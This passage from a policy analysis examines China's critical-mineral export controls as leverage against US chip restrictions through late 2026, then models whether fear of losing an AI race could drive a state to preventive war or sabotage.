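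Neither test for foreign-made goods took effect. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the notice on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). For the 29 days before the suspension, only the part of the notice about goods produced in China was in force.

### The bargain at Busan

Trump answered the October notices by threatening a 100 per cent duty on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. He and Xi met in Busan on 30 October and agreed to de-escalate, and China suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November it also suspended the second clause of the December 2024 notice until 27 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US*. BIS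 suspended its rule on subsidiaries the next day.

According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the subsidiaries rule in exchange for China pausing its rare-earth restrictions. This exchange supports the idea that the rule provoked the restrictions but doesn't prove it, because the same truce also covered soybeans and tariffs.

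Beijing suspended the earlier ban even though the chip controls that provoked it remained in force and Trump said that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would still not go to China. Whatever had originally caused the ban, by late 2025 it had become something Beijing could trade for relief elsewhere.

Despite the truce, China added ten American companies to its export control list in June 2026 and restricted 46 from government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026). These measures targeted named companies and did not change the rules for general mineral supplies to the United States.

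### November 2026

The two governments agreed in September to extend the Busan truce to 10 January 2027 (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027*, 2026). They carried this out on 9 November, three days after their trade negotiators held a video call. China extended its pause on the October 2025 rules (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). It also continued to suspend extra tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 other companies (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs*, 2026). Washington extended its pause on the subsidiaries rule to the same date.

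A week later, on 16 November, BIS released its rule on rented computing power, just as Trump set off to meet Xi. The Korea Times notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. The rule also had domestic causes. It followed reports that the Commerce Department had failed to stop chip smuggling, and the resignation of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known critic of chip controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed the Commerce Department to issue it.

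The rule took effect on 19 November. Its threshold of 12 million units of processing performance equals only about 760 H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) sets out several provisions that make it hard to avoid:

- BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot escape by spreading its chips over several sites.
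- The rule covers computing power supplied through an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company.
- It applies to American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the value.
- If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

The provision on foreign-made equipment is stricter than China's 0.1 per cent test, though it covers a much narrower range of goods. The rule also stops chip factories and packaging firms from certifying for themselves that advanced chips for Chinese designers do not need a licence. TSMC and Samsung then paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

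ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Using a model, it also estimates that each 10% of this rented capacity that BIS stops would put China's frontier computing power a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Enforcement is doubtful. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, the exemption for recommendation systems could prove very broad, and Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang a week after the rule came out.

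Beijing objected the day after the rule came out. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" but also asked for talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

China could have carried out this threat simply by letting its pause on the December 2024 ban expire on 27 November (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). Stan also describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. By Beijing's account, Washington had just broken this bargain. Yet on 24 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, China extended the pause to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility", according to Global Times.

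Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told VOA that with the extension, the pause would end around the same time as the tariff truce. Most of the restrictions stayed in force.

| Chinese restriction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
| Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony and the five metals of February 2025 | In force |
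| Licences for the seven rare earths of April 2025 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| October 2025 rules, including the 0.1 per cent test | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The seven rare earths include dysprosium and terbium, so the materials for the strongest magnets still need case-by-case approval, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses. US officials complained in November that magnets were arriving too slowly.

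China's restraint over the new chip rule may not last. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain American licences, so both Chinese pauses will expire before the rule fully affects those data centres. Beijing can wait to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule and still have its simplest countermeasure available.

### Robots instead of minerals

On 30 November, two weeks after the chip rule, China announced export licence requirements for certain legged robots and related parts, software and technology, starting on 29 December. This could be the promised countermeasure. The controls include software for collecting data and training robot models, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots*. *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests that Beijing may want to use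 its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains as leverage.

Timing alone can't show whether the chip rule prompted the measure, because Washington had also announced plans on 25 November for a 20 per cent tariff on China. The measure also looks like ordinary export control. It applies to robots that meet any of several thresholds, such as moving at 20 kilometres an hour or working at 55°C, and the ministry says armies could use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Xinhua reported that officials told several foreign governments about it in advance through regular export-control channels. None of this rules out a link to the chip rule, but China probably began work on such detailed thresholds before November.

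China may impose more restrictions. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, an article on a German investor site, cites a Reuters report that China plans controls on some AI and biotechnology products. It also says that Trump and Xi will meet again on 14 and 15 December, when both governments will have reason to bring something to bargain with.

### Retaliation, bargaining and a system in the making

Retaliation best explains the timing of most restrictions. Five of the seven came within ten days of a major American measure, and another came three days after the Dutch limits. Some of this could be coincidence, because Washington restricts Chinese companies so often that almost any Chinese announcement will follow an American one. But coincidence is a poor explanation for December 2024, when China acted within a day and singled out the United States.

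In November 2026, China kept minerals out of its response to the new chip rule, even though that rule arguably threatened Chinese AI developers more directly than the one of December 2024. Bargaining over trade explains this restraint, which retaliation cannot. In December 2024, China had no truce to protect, and Biden had only weeks left in office. Two years later, Beijing stood to lose a pause on tariffs and on the subsidiaries rule, and it had another meeting with Trump to prepare for. Bargaining also explains why China suspended the gallium ban without getting the chip controls lifted.

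Many of the licence requirements fit neither explanation well. At Busan, China offered to suspend the ban but kept these requirements, which it could have offered to remove if it had introduced them only to gain concessions. One would expect China to keep them if it wanted both lasting control over strategic exports and the information that applicants must supply about their customers.

China had been building the legal basis for its restrictions for years. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and regulations issued in October 2024 gave officials authority over certain goods made abroad. Geopolitechs traces the foreign-goods provisions of Notice 61 to Article 49 of those regulations. China therefore claimed this power about six weeks before the US chip controls of December 2024 and almost a year before the US rule on subsidiaries.

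Even if China was building its export control system anyway, American controls probably influenced its design, including where they did not trigger a particular restriction. Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, before the Chinese law took effect, and China's provisions on foreign goods closely resemble American ones. Controls unrelated to AI probably had the same effect, so the influence came from American export policy in general.

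Without the chip controls, China would probably not have banned gallium and germanium sales to the United States in December 2024. It might have required export licences for those metals and graphite later than it did, or for fewer products. It would very likely still have restricted the five metals and the seven rare earths in 2025. The October 2025 rules are the hardest to judge, because the subsidiaries rule also affected companies outside the chip industry, and the two countries were disputing tariffs, port fees and blacklists at the same time.

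### Whether any restriction answered race language

No Chinese mineral restriction was clearly a response to an American official's statement about an AI race. Notices 46 and 61 do not mention a race, AGI or American dominance, and Notice 61 refers to AI only in connection with military use. China's mineral policy has also not tracked American rhetoric. After the Trump administration published "Winning the Race" in July 2025, China announced no major mineral restriction for eleven weeks, and then acted ten days after the American rule on subsidiaries. In November 2026 Trump boasted about American superintelligence at the APEC summit, and within days China extended its pause on the gallium ban.

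The November rule is a further test because it combined a restriction with grand language. BIS calls the items it covers "advanced Super Intelligence" computing items. In the reported protests, China objected that the rule abused export controls, broke the understanding between the leaders and endangered supply chains, but did not complain about the name.

Treating AI as a race could still matter by making American rules stricter. This is plausible for the November rule, since Bessent's Treasury helped write it two months after he said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead in AI. But the rule's stated purpose was to close a gap in existing controls, and the smuggling reports had pressured the Commerce Department to do that.

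Race framing may also have contributed to the December 2024 ban. This would be true if belief in a decisive advantage led the Biden administration to adopt harsher chip controls than its military aims required, and if Beijing would have tolerated milder ones. Neither condition is easy to establish, because Raimondo gave a military reason for the controls and China had also objected to earlier, milder versions.

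## What the mineral restrictions cost and what they won

China's mineral restrictions have cost the American economy as a whole very little, but they forced carmakers to cut production in 2025 and left makers of military optics short of germanium. They also gave Beijing more leverage in trade talks, where it won lower tariffs and the suspension of an American blacklist rule. The restrictions did not get the chip controls lifted or stop Washington from tightening them in November 2026.

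### How a cheap metal can stop a factory

American companies spent only about $15 million on imported gallium metal in 2025. Losing so little metal could still matter, for example to makers of electric cars, which use gallium in power chips. Refiners recover gallium from the liquid used to process bauxite, the ore of aluminium. A chipmaker grows a thin layer of gallium nitride on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into chips. An electronics supplier builds the chips into a converter, which adjusts the voltage from the main battery for the car's other equipment, and the carmaker installs it. Gallium nitride switches faster than silicon and withstands higher voltages, so the battery can be lighter and the car can go further.

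One such chip from Navitas contains about 95 micrograms of gallium, according to Opportimes' *Refined Gallium Supply*, so a kilogram is enough for more than ten million chips. At $2,100 a kilogram, roughly the market price in March 2026, the gallium in each chip costs about a fiftieth of a cent. The carmaker would hardly notice if that price rose tenfold. But if the chipmaker could get no gallium, the carmaker would have no converter until its supplier redesigned it to use silicon.

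### The Geological Survey's estimate

Shortly before China's December 2024 ban, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, estimated what a total cut-off would cost the United States. Their model for the US Geological Survey works in four steps:

1. China cuts its net exports to the whole world by up to 100 per cent, for up to a year. Existing stocks replace some of the loss.
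2. Prices rise until users give up enough metal, and other producers supply enough more, to balance the market.
3. American supplies fall by the same percentage as those of every other country outside China.
4. A table of what 405 American industries buy from one another shows how the shortage spreads. The model looks for the pattern of output closest to normal that uses no more metal than is available.

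The second step depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly users respond to price. If the price rises from *P* to *P′*, users buy (*P′*/*P*)^ε times as much as before. For gallium, ε is −0.53 and a total cut-off multiplies the price by about 2.6. Since 2.6^−0.53 is about 0.6, users outside China have about 40 per cent less gallium. The price of germanium rises by only 26 per cent and supplies fall by 5.5 per cent, because other countries had larger stocks and produced more of their own.

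The estimated loss of American output is $3.1 billion for gallium alone, $0.4 billion for germanium alone and $3.4 billion for both, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. The gallium loss is about 200 times what American companies paid for imported gallium metal in 2025, but only 0.013 per cent of the US economy. Nearly half of it falls on semiconductor makers, and the rest is spread over many industries, including circuit boards, car electronics and computers. Higher prices account for 6 per cent of the gallium loss, and the rest comes from goods that companies cannot make.

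The model doesn't account for companies further down the supply chain switching products, for example from fibre-optic cable to wireless equipment, which raises the estimate. It also treats all forms of each metal as interchangeable and leaves out foreign-made devices that Americans might no longer be able to buy, which lowers the estimate. It measures only economic output, so a delay to a missile sensor counts the same as a delay to a toy of equal value.

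China's actual ban also differed from the modeled one in that it applied only to the United States, and buyers elsewhere could resell the metal. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, so the real loss from gallium was probably far below $3.1 billion. Germanium imports, however, fell by about two-thirds. The model therefore probably overstates the harm from the gallium shortage and understates the harm from the germanium shortage.

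### Prices and defence suppliers

By September 2026, gallium and germanium cost nine to ten times as much as in 2023, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026). Nassar and colleagues predicted a much smaller rise, but their model covers only a year and assumes that demand does not grow. The AI boom, new fibre-optic networks and wider use of infrared cameras have increased demand. Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* (2026) reports that a conflict in the Middle East also disrupted aluminium production, and with it the supply of gallium.

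Some American buyers also paid less than the quoted prices. The market price of gallium was about $940 a kilogram at the start of 2025 and then rose, but Schnebele's figures imply that US importers paid an average of about $600 that year. Some probably had older contracts or bought less pure metal.

Makers of infrared optics for weapons and thermal cameras have had particular trouble. Jessica DeGroote Nelson of Edmund Optics, an American manufacturer, told Reuters (carried by Kitco) that no other material can replace germanium without a new design. Some of her customers buy germanium before they have finished designing a product, which protects them but leaves less for everyone else. Another optics company halved its use of germanium in 18 months and raised its prices. It said many customers would pay the current price, but there was not enough metal to supply them.

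These costs are closely tied to the chip controls, since China imposed the December 2024 ban one day after a new chip rule. Suspending the ban has not helped military suppliers much, because China still prohibits dual-use exports for military purposes. Even so, the companies describe shortages, redesigns and higher prices, but no halted weapons programmes. The Pentagon also had a reserve of germanium but none of gallium, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited by United Nations University.

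The ban forced some American companies to bring in metal through third countries, as Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* reports. This was legally risky because the Chinese notice made resellers anywhere in the world liable. Direct trade did not quickly resume after China suspended the ban. Six months later, in May 2026, China exported gallium only to Japan, according to Nurmamat (2026), in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*.

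### Factory stoppages and magnet shipments

The tariff war, rather than the chip controls, caused a more sudden disruption in the supply of rare-earth magnets. China's exports of them fell sharply in April and May 2025, and carmakers around the world had to cut production, according to Telegraph India's *China’s rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025). By August, exports had recovered to 6,146 tonnes, the most in seven months, and over the first nine months of the year they were only 7.5 per cent lower than in 2024. The damage came from losing so many magnets within two months, before manufacturers could find others.

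Shipments to the United States have since steadied below their level before the restrictions. The table draws on two 2026 articles in The Business Times, *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* and *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet*, and on UNN's *China's rare earth magnet exports to US hit nine-month high*.

| Period | Chinese magnets shipped to the US, tonnes a month |
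|---|---|
| 2022–2024, average | 586 |
| 2024, average | 621 |
| September 2025 | 421 |
| October 2025 | 656 |
| First half of 2026, average | 479 |
| August 2026 | 512 |
| January–August 2026, average | About 504 |

The 2026 average is 14 per cent below the 2022–2024 level and 19 per cent below the 2024 average. This doesn't prove that Beijing is withholding licences, because the figures leave out magnets inside finished products and American companies may have ordered fewer. But before Xi's visit to Washington in September, China hoped to offer more licences as a bargaining chip, according to people cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. It could make that offer only if it was holding some licences back, or at least could have issued them faster.

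American officials have complained, but not very forcefully. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, gave China a "passing grade" on mineral supplies in May and later called its compliance "not perfect". Some officials believe China "overpromised and underdelivered", a former colleague told The National.

### Allies and Chinese exporters

Most of China's licence requirements apply to every country, so American allies have been harmed by disputes they did not start. They also have less to bargain with. In October 2025, as relations between Washington and Beijing improved, magnet shipments to the United States rose by 56 per cent while those to the European Union fell. The customs data do not show why they fell. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* describes a further worry that heavy American spending on minerals from outside China could leave Europe even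 more dependent on Beijing.

Japan had a longer interruption. China stopped selling it gallium and germanium in early 2026 after a quarrel over Taiwan and security. Gallium sales resumed in May with a shipment of 6,000 kilograms, but germanium was still on hold in June. The chip controls did not cause that quarrel, but they may have contributed to the licensing system of 2023, which Beijing could then use in disputes that had nothing to do with chips.

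Chinese rare-earth exporters have done well so far. Between January and October 2026 they shipped 8.7 per cent less than a year earlier but earned 46.4 per cent more, or $584 million, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). The average price per tonne therefore rose by about 60 per cent. China Rare Earth Group, a leading producer, reported that its revenue fell 12 per cent in the first half of the year while its profit rose 47 per cent, according to Global Times' *China’s Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%* (2026). The company credited industrial policy and stronger demand. Chinese producers may lose some of these gains later if high prices help foreign competitors start up.

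### What Beijing won at the negotiating table

The first clear exchange came in mid-2025, after talks in London. China began approving export licences, and the United States lifted restrictions on aircraft engines, ethane and chip-design software, according to a Politico report carried by the Greek site ekriti.gr. Beijing mainly regained access to goods it had recently lost. But chip-design software is part of the wider technology dispute, so the deal shows that Beijing could use minerals to win relief from more than tariffs.

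China gained more at Busan in October 2025. Trump halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to fentanyl, dropped his threat of a further 100 per cent duty and postponed the rule that blacklisted subsidiaries. Tobin Marcus of Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, credited both China's rare-earth controls and its boycott of American soybeans, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr, which relays a CNBC report. Because China used both, it is hard to say how much the mineral controls achieved alone. They did at least delay an American technology restriction, since the subsidiaries rule affected many Chinese technology companies.

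The main chip controls stayed in place. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but this was probably not another concession in exchange for minerals, because Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers.

### The reported understanding on technology

The broader bargain behind the truce, in which minerals flow as long as Washington adds no new technology restrictions, is unwritten. NDTV Profit calls it a tacit understanding but names no official who confirms it. Neither government has published such a promise, but the narrower exchange of the subsidiaries rule for China's October 2025 rules is well documented.

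The behaviour of both governments gives the broader understanding some support. The White House avoided a public quarrel over magnet shipments, although officials there and in Greer's office thought China was breaking the agreement. When the United States restricted rented computing power in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But the ministry did not say that Trump had promised to stop issuing chip rules, and Beijing had objected to earlier rules in similar terms.

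Each government could also claim that it had kept its side of the unwritten deal, which is why such deals are easy to make but hard to enforce. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington presents the November rule as closing loopholes, not as a new restriction. American officials had complained about slow magnet deliveries only days earlier, so they could also argue that China had failed first.

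If the understanding existed, it did not deter Washington from a major restriction. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. American officials either thought the understanding allowed the rule or expected Beijing to let it pass. So far Beijing has not responded with mineral restrictions, and a week after the rule it extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban.

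The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives two reasons for this restraint. Beijing wants to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. The extension also came hours after Trump helped Jensen Huang, an opponent of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia. Chinese officials could reasonably have taken that as a sign that enforcement would be weak.

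China's restraint is more consistent with a loose expectation that both sides would avoid serious new measures than with a firm bargain that one breach would cancel. It also shows a limit to China's leverage, because if China cut off minerals to punish a single chip rule, the United States could bring back the subsidiaries rule and the suspended tariffs, and Beijing would lose most of what it had gained.

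### How long the leverage will last

On 17 November, Trump said the United States would catch up with China on rare earths within ten months. "Everything that we need we'll have in 10 months," he told reporters. Independent estimates are much longer. The Business Times reports that alternative supplies of magnets are expected to take years. For gallium and germanium, Kitco gives forecasts from the research firm S&P Global:

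| Metal | Supply outside China, end of 2026 | Shortfall | Supply outside China, 2030 | Share of demand outside China still unmet in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 20 tonnes | 678 tonnes | 386 tonnes | 65% |
| Germanium | 31 tonnes | 177 tonnes | 126 tonnes | About 52% |

Trump was talking about American needs, which are much smaller. The United States uses about 19 tonnes of gallium metal a year, almost exactly what S&P expects all countries outside China to be able to produce by the end of 2026. It could nearly meet its needs without China if it outbid its allies for almost all of that metal, but Japan and Europe would then depend on China even more. S&P's forecast seems to include little of the 100 tonnes of idle capacity that Schnebele estimates, and Nassar and colleagues doubted that idle plants could restart at once.

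New projects are under way. Australia and the United States have pledged more than $3.5 billion for critical minerals, and the Greek company METLEN aims to produce 50 tonnes of gallium a year by 2028. Titan Mining expects to begin producing germanium in New York state by the end of 2026, enough for 7 to 10 per cent of American demand. In rare earths, USA Rare Earth began large-scale shipments from Brazil in October, according to Kumaresan (2026), in *USAR, CRML, UAMY, MP Stocks Drop Premarket*. American arms makers will need such suppliers by 1 January 2027, when magnets in US defence goods will be barred from containing material mined or processed in China, according to *Zeitdruck bei schweren Seltenen Erden* (2026).

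Substitutes help in some products. Optics companies are trying zinc selenide, silicon and special glass in place of germanium, and some chipmakers are replacing gallium arsenide with indium phosphide. But China has required export licences for indium since February 2025, and chipmakers already report shortages of indium phosphide wafers. Companies that switch to indium phosphide may therefore still depend on China.

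Jack Bedder, who runs the consultancy Project Blue, thinks the West could substantially reduce its dependence on Chinese gallium and germanium within five years but is much less likely to end it. Chinese producers have enormous capacity and low costs, so new Western plants will probably need government help, such as guaranteed minimum prices. Beijing has a reason to use its leverage sparingly, because a cut-off makes Western mines and refineries look like good investments, while a long truce lets cheap Chinese material return. Shares in four American-listed mineral companies had already fallen by 28 to 56 per cent in 2026 when the truce was last extended.

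### Escalation, then bargaining

China's mineral restrictions escalated its dispute with the United States from 2023 to October 2025. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes the licensing of gallium and germanium in July 2023 as a "warning shot" meant to limit wider harm. China's later measures threatened many more industries, and in the last of them it claimed authority over some goods made abroad. Washington was also adding restrictions during this period.

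Since Busan, the two governments have mostly bargained within limits. China's reprisals in June 2026 targeted named companies, and its response to the November chip rule has so far not involved minerals. Both sides had learned in 2025 how much the other could hurt them, which probably encouraged restraint. But this restraint is only a year old and depends on short extensions. When Washington announced plans in late November for a new 20 per cent tariff on China, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman asked for talks and said Beijing "reserves the right to take necessary measures", according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

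## Whether fear of losing would lead a state to attack

A government that expects its rival to win the AI race has a reason to attack before the rival finishes. Political scientists' general models of this motive show that it could lead even a well-informed government to start a war, but only if the government thought both that it was likely to lose nearly all its power and that it could fight without suffering a nuclear attack. A government would need less fear to sabotage the rival's AI project, so sabotage is the more likely form of attack. Much of the danger is that the rival might respond with something worse.

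### Why a promise of restraint would not be enough

War destroys lives and wealth, so in principle there is always a settlement that both governments would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail to reach one.

One reason is that governments hide what they know. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, so they refused real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not prove its strength to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. AI would create a similar difficulty, because a government could hardly prove what its models can or cannot do without exposing them to theft.

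The other reason, which Fearon calls a commitment problem, explains preventive war. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than another. Both want to avoid a war, so the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But nobody could enforce the promise later, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, so the declining state may fight while it still can. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining leverage over the oil supply, although Iraq was never going to invade America.

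Aschenbrenner proposes a deal in which the United States, when on the verge of winning, promises not to interfere in China's affairs. The deal has a serious commitment problem, because a decisive advantage would free the United States to break that promise. If Chinese leaders saw this coming, they could attack before the offer was made.

Preventive war differs from the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis did much to develop as an idea. A state could largely escape the security dilemma by proving that its intentions were peaceful. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both governments understand each other's motives perfectly and still fight. Friendlier language about AI could therefore ease a security dilemma while doing little about the commitment problem that leads to preventive war. Race framing can make both worse because it makes motives look hostile and spreads the belief that power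 is about to shift permanently.

A rising state can reduce the danger by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. In AI, a state might sell its rival chips, share models or delay a project. Chip controls do the opposite, and they increase this danger only if China believes that AI will be decisive.

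### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two states share a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, which might stand for territory, trade or influence. The lagging state would win a war with probability 0.3, and the winner would take the whole prize for all ten years. Fighting would do the lagging state damage worth 0.5. Its expected value from war is therefore 0.3 × 10 − 0.5, or 2.5.

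In peace the lagging state gets 0.3 a year, in line with its strength. But with probability *q* the rival's AI proves decisive, and the lagging state gets nothing from the second year on. Peace is then worth 0.3 + 9 × 0.3 × (1 − *q*), or 3 − 2.7*q*. That is less than the 2.5 it expects from attacking when *q* is above 0.5/2.7, so the lagging state attacks if it thinks the chance that its rival's AI will prove decisive is higher than about 19 per cent.

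| Version of the example | Chance of decisive AI above which the lagging state attacks |
|---|---|
| As described | 19% |
| The rival's AI only halves the lagging state's share | 37% |
| The rival concedes the whole first year's prize | 44% |
| War costs 3, as a nuclear war might | Never |

The concession helps, but it may not be enough to prevent war. The leading state can hand over everything it has this year, but it can't commit itself to concessions in later years. If decisive AI were certain, the most it could credibly offer the other state would be worth 1, while war would still be worth 2.5 to that state.

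*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives a general rule that war breaks out if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the amount the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose the leading state would also lose 0.5 by fighting, so that peace saves 1 in total. The leading state can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.5, or 6.5, from a war today. With decisive AI, it could take all 9 that remain after the first year. Its position improves by 2.5, more than the 1 that peace saves, so no believable bargain prevents the war. If the same gain came gradually, each year's shift might be smaller than the saving, and the leading state could keep the peace with a series of concessions. The diffusion view of AI, in which countries gain strength gradually, therefore implies a much smaller danger of preventive war than the winner-take-all view.

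The example leaves out an important alternative, which is to wait. A real government might learn within a few months that its rival's system was disappointing or could be copied. It would attack at once only if it thought it would soon be unable to.

### How often fear of decline has led to war

The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war". But Taylor was counting only wars. A fair test of whether fear of losing leads states to attack would also count the times when a great power saw a rival overtaking it and did not attack.

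Even in 1914, fear of decline was only part of the cause of war. German leaders' worry about Russia's growing army made them willing to risk a general war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so Fearon thinks the preventive motive combined with miscalculation. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

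The early nuclear age offers closer parallels. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither attack, although it could see both shifts in power coming. This is somewhat reassuring, but the parallel is imperfect because a decisive AI would let a rival disarm the United States, while Soviet and Chinese bombs only let those countries deter it.

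Statistical studies give a rough idea of how dangerous arms races have been, though the results depend heavily on how researchers count. In Michael Wallace's (1979) study of 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965, war followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came with an arms race and in only 3 of the other 71. Paul Diehl (1983) used different measures, partly because Wallace had counted the world wars as many separate disputes. He found that only a quarter of disputes preceded by a mutual military build-up led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars in his study came without one. Katzke and Futerman claim that arms races can cause conflict, citing Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005).

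Wallace's 82 per cent and Diehl's 25 per cent describe what happened after a serious dispute had already begun, so neither is the probability that an AI race would end in war. Rivals also often arm because they expect to fight, so an arms race may be as much a symptom of hostility as a cause of war. Many of the cases predate nuclear weapons. The studies suggest that building up arms makes an existing dispute more dangerous, but they can't show whether competition between AI companies has the same effect.

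### Nuclear weapons on both sides

In the worked example, the lagging state loses everything if its rival's AI is decisive. For that to happen to a nuclear power, the rival's AI would have to defeat nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, for example by using a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once, but those rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also leave its rivals unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

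Hendrycks and his colleagues list mostly the same ways AI might bring about a monopoly as Aschenbrenner does, but add a "fog of war machine" that would deceive an enemy about what was happening. They describe these as possibilities and don't say how likely each is.

Even a defence that stopped 99 per cent of missiles, as Israel and its allies did against Iran, would not be enough to rule out retaliation. If 50 warheads survived a first strike and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one did. The attacker would also have to trust a system that nobody had tested in a nuclear war. Subnuclear dominance therefore looks much easier to achieve, and it would leave the lagging state weaker but able to refuse the most extreme demands. This outcome is closer to the version of the example in which the lagging state keeps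 half its share and the threshold for attack is about twice as high.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people access to destructive capabilities. If AGI mainly widened access, destroying one rival's leading project would not remove the threat.

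Nuclear weapons also protect the leading state while its AI is unfinished. If China attacked American data centres, the United States could retaliate with the arsenal it already has. In the example, a war that might bring a loss of 3 is never worthwhile, however sure the lagging state is that it will lose the race. Katzke and Futerman think China might expect to keep such a war limited. They note that Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. But these facts do not show that Chinese leaders think they could bomb the American mainland without starting a larger war.

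The build-up suggests a safer response to American AI than attacking. Chinese strategists want what they call "asymmetric strategic stability", which requires the two powers to remain vulnerable to each other. China could try to preserve this stability by building more missiles and hiding them better. That would be expensive and might lead to an ordinary arms race, but it is less risky than war and would work against many possible AI breakthroughs. A fast enough breakthrough would leave China no time to build and hide the missiles, so the speed of AI progress matters as much as its eventual military value.

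### Judging a shift that has not happened yet

A state can't start a preventive war over a shift in power it doesn't foresee. In the simplest models of preventive war, everyone knows how far and how fast power will shift, but with AI, leaders would be guessing.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the largest and fastest shifts in power usually come from a government's decision to arm, above all with nuclear weapons. The threat of attack can deter a government from starting a programme that its rival would certainly notice. But if the rival might miss it, the government has a reason to try in secret, and the rival has a reason to attack on suspicion. Their example is the 2003 Iraq War, which the United States launched over weapons programmes that did not exist. A similar mistake about AI is easy to imagine, because a secret training run is harder to rule out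 than a uranium enrichment plant.

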